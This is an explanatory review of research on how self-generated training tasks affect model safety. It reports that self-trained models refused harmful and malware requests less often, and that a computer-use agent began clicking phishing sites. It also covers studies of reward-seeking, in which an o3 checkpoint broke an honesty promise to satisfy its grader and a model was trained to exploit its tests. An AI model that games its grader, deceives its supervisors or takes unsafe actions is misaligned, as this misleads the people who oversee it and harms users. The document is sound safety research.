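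Absolute Zero's induction exercises show how self-written tasks could teach a proxy goal. The solver sees examples and a description, but the system never checks that the description is accurate. Suppose a program sorts a list and removes duplicates, as the examples show, but the description mentions only sorting. The solver then earns the reward only if it follows the examples. After many such exercises, a model might trust examples over written instructions in general. This would be a mistake when a user has described the task carefully but got an example wrong. This is a conjecture, and a simple test would be to give the trained model coding requests whose examples conflict with the written instructions.

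The proposer would have little incentive to correct this habit. If the solver always followed the examples, it would fail every exercise that required it to follow the description instead. The proposer would then get no reward for those exercises, because their solve rate would be zero. Teachers that choose levels by learnability have the same problem.

The question matters more for agents that act on a user's behalf. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores a simulated environment, completes a task there and records the resulting state. The solver then has to reach the same state. Like Alice in asymmetric self-play, this proposer can set only tasks that it has shown to be possible. In a simulated collection of everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 25.2% of the test tasks before this training and 59.7% after it. The same model reached 62.7%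 when trained on human-written tasks.

People wrote the test tasks, so the exercises had clearly not drifted too far to be useful. But according to the paper's ethics statement, the checks measure whether the agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. If the proposer deleted a user's old messages while exploring and recorded the result as a task, the solver would earn full reward for deleting them too.

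## Safety measured before and after self-generated training

A model can get better at proofs and programs while losing behavior that its exercises don't test, such as refusing to help with a crime. Shao and colleagues looked for such losses by sending the same harmful requests to models before and after self-training.

### Harmful requests to the Absolute Zero models

They tested four published Absolute Zero models, which started from the general and coding versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The requests came from four sets:

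- **HarmBench** has 400 harmful requests, and a classifier marks each answer safe or unsafe.
- **HEx-PHI** has 300. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 1 to 5, and anything better than the worst score counts as safe.
- **SALAD-Bench** has about 21,300 questions and its own classifier.
- **RedCode-Gen** has 160 requests for malware. GPT-4o grades the answers, and the table counts only clear refusals. Only the coding models took this test.

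| Model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

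Safety declined in all 14 comparisons. Some of the declines are small enough that they could be due to the choice of questions. For example, the 7B general model's drop on HarmBench was 18 answers out of 400. But the smallest drop on SALAD-Bench was about 1,200 answers, far too many to be explained by the choice of questions.

The largest change is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. These requests are written as programming tasks, so they also most closely resemble the self-written exercises. The refusal count doesn't measure how much working malware the model produced, because irrelevant or broken code also counts as a failure to refuse.

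Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe answers trended downward throughout, without the sudden drop that a single bad batch of exercises would probably have caused.

### A computer-use agent that stopped avoiding phishing sites

Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent, the computer-use agent from the first section, on 140 cases selected from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. A rule-based check recorded how often the agent completed an unsafe action. The table shows results for six of the ten categories.

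| Category | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Multimedia | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Phishing websites | 18.2% | 71.4% |
| Phishing email | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Social media | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| *All ten categories* | 39.5% | 55.3% |

The categories average only 14 cases each, so the individual rows are rough. The overall rise is harder to put down to chance.

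Some of the increase may reflect greater competence. On ordinary tasks in a word processor, the agent's success rate rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, and an agent that can't operate a program can't do much harm with it. But GPT-4o separately judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and the rate of unsafe intent also rose in most categories. After self-training, the agent clicked on phishing websites, which it had avoided before. Greater competence doesn't easily explain that change, because clicking a link takes little skill.

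### Did the self-written tasks cause the decline?

The four Absolute Zero models began as base models, which are trained to predict text but haven't had the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and cautious. Before the self-generated training, they already gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the HarmBench requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well deliberate safety training survives. A base model may also score as safe because its answer is too confused to be harmful. If so, becoming more capable would lower its safety score. That can't explain the RedCode-Gen result, because only a clear refusal counts as safe there.

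Two other systems started from models with more safety to lose. SEAgent started from a model that had undergone preference training. AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks and then trains on trajectories from them, started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an assistant model. It also became less safe on a benchmark of 2,000 agent tasks.

The ordinary effects of fine-tuning could explain much of the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues examined the exercises and solutions from an Absolute Zero run and found coding tasks with no explicitly unsafe content. They note that earlier studies found that models refuse harmful requests less often after fine-tuning on harmless data.

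The reward could plausibly explain this. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong but properly formatted one earns −0.5, and one with formatting errors earns −1. A refusal would therefore always earn a negative reward, and no exercise contains a request that the model should refuse. After many exercises, a model might become more likely to answer whatever it is asked. Training on human-written coding problems with the same reward would have the same effect.

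One experiment separates some of the possible causes. Shao and colleagues collected every correct solution from a self-play run and trained a fresh copy of the 7B coding model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning:

| 7B coding model | Safe answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 70.5% |
| After self-play with reinforcement learning | 63.5% |
| After imitating the correct solutions | 52.25% |

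They conclude that optimization pressure might be a primary cause. That is a loose reading, because both methods optimize the model and differ in more than their objective. For example, imitation uses only the successes, while reinforcement learning also uses the failures. A firmer conclusion is that safety can decline even when the model doesn't write its own tasks during training, because ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of the same exercises caused a larger decline.

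The exercises in both versions were still self-written. The tables compare each model with its own starting point or with another model trained on the same exercises, but not with one trained equally long on problems that people wrote. If such a control had fallen from 70.5% to 64%, self-written tasks would account for only half a point of the seven-point decline. If the control had ended at 70%, they would account for nearly all of it. Controls of this general kind are feasible. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, used a baseline with matched compute to study whether reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and fairness improves a model's behavior more broadly.

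### Restoring some of the refusals

Shao and colleagues tested one way to restore safety after self-training. They applied DPO, the preference method that AgentHER also uses, to the self-trained 7B general model, using 1,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset. The share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64.0% measured before self-training.

The improvement is 13 answers out of 400, which is too few to be sure the repair worked. If the estimate is right, a small amount of safety training recovers most of a small loss. But that training requires outside data and human supervision, which self-training was meant to avoid.

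They also recommend testing the safety of each self-modified version before it goes into use and keeping earlier versions so that operators can go back to them. They did not test this procedure. The gradual decline in the 200-step runs suggests that a safety test could miss many small losses adding up if it compared each version only with the previous one, so it would need to compare each version with the original model as well.

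### The "uh-oh moment"

When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Absolute Zero, the model occasionally produced *chains of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) that they considered concerning. They called this an "uh-oh moment", published an example and asked for more research on safety-aware training.

One chain of thought shows that the trained model can produce such text, but not that self-training made it more common. The original Llama might produce it too, as might a copy trained on human-written exercises. The word "occasionally" doesn't specify a rate, and people tend to publish the most striking example they find. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction and commentary about menacing AI, so an alarming sentence may be unrelated to what the model does next.

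A more informative study would count such passages in equal samples from all three models, then check whether they predict the models' actions. It would still miss motives the models don't write down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a test based on behavior because, they point out, a model can act on a belief without stating it, and its stated reasoning often doesn't correspond clearly to its final action.

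### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, concerns *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be an evaluation, a monitor, or the program that scores the model's answers in training. A model that never represents the grader, such as a simulated walker that has learned to cross gaps, can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker in this sense.

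Reward-seeking is a proxy goal that is unusually hard to expose. In the coin game, moving the coin away from the end of the level shows which one the agent pursues. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward on every task, so varying the tasks doesn't expose it. A regret-based teacher doesn't help either, because it calculates regret from the same reward, and that regret would be zero.

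Højmark and colleagues separate the two by changing what the model believes:

1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents which imply that the grader prefers one behavior and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same task, without mentioning these preferences in the prompt.
4. They measure how far the copies' behavior differs, and whether it follows the grader or the developer.

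Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may treat them as false or detect that it is being tested. In one example, a model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the work only by lying. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

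| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly followed whichever preferences the documents assigned to the grader. Before it was given any documents, it had already broken the promise at close to the higher rate.

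The team tested harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks, across 14 coding tasks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, although the strength of this trend varied by task. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, the effect stayed flat or changed comparatively little during training. This comparison is an important control because both effects should have grown if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better.

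Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers evaluated a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 results come from one run without safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the same effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because it was one person's project during a training course and used a different model with different training.

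### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures responsible. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

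A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or by reasoning about what the grader will accept, which works everywhere. Each trick starts with a weight of 1 in its own environment, and reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 0.001. Each round of practice takes place in one environment and raises the weight of every strategy that works there by 1%. The model gets 1,000 rounds, divided equally among the environments.

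| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of grader reasoning | Share of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 21 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 145 | 21 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 21 | 89% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.2 | 21 | 94% |

The general strategy gets the same amount of practice in every row. It comes to dominate because each trick gets less.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with its own toy model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still take over if training is more diverse. The boundary at which it takes over is roughly a straight line when starting probability and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

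The same argument applies to every strategy that transfers, including careful reading, checking one's work and trying to do what the user asked. If the grader is always right, trying to do what the user asked earns as much as seeking reward, and variety gives neither an advantage over the other. This changes when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that doing what the user asked succeeds in 95% of rounds and reward-seeking in all of them. After 1,000 rounds, the ratio of reward-seeking to doing what the user asked has grown by a factor of about 1.6, which wouldn't matter much if doing what the user asked had started out ten times as common. After 10,000 rounds, the factor is about 145. On this reasoning, variety removes narrow tricks from the competition, and which general strategy wins then depends on grader errors and the length of training.

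Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favor equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader in that setting. A model that wants to follow instructions can then score nearly as high as one that wants reward. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

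### What this implies for generated environments

Neither the o3 study nor the framework is about self-generated curricula. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of one run, but they didn't isolate the effect of task variety or compare self-written tasks with human-written ones. Apollo Research reports testing the framework empirically on several training pipelines, but the framework is about reinforcement learning in general.

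The prediction still matters for systems that generate many environments, if the learner can represent a grader. POET's walkers almost certainly can't, but language models can. The number of exercises is a poor measure of variety. Absolute Zero can write thousands of programs, but they all belong to three types of exercise with one answer format and one Python checker, so a narrow habit could work in most of them. A system like OMNI-EPIC, which writes a new success test for each task, makes such habits less useful. But it also has more chances to write a faulty test, and when a test is faulty, guessing what it checks works better than doing the task.

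More variety could therefore weaken one kind of proxy goal and strengthen another. In the grid worlds, varied levels taught the mouse to look for the cheese instead of the corner, because going to the corner stopped earning reward. The goal of seeking reward itself would keep earning reward however much the levels varied, so the same variety could strengthen that goal.

The features of the tasks may matter as well as their number. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalized. If the same holds for language models, a curriculum whose tasks all display their scoring rules could encourage reward-seeking more than an equally varied one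 that hides them.

A direct test would train copies of one model with equal compute, using few or many kinds of environment and tasks written by either the model or people. It would then apply the contrasting documents to each copy. Comparing the few-environment and many-environment copies would show the effect of variety, and comparing the two sources of tasks would show whether self-generation adds to that effect. Testing the same copies on HarmBench's harmful requests would also provide the control that the safety comparisons need.
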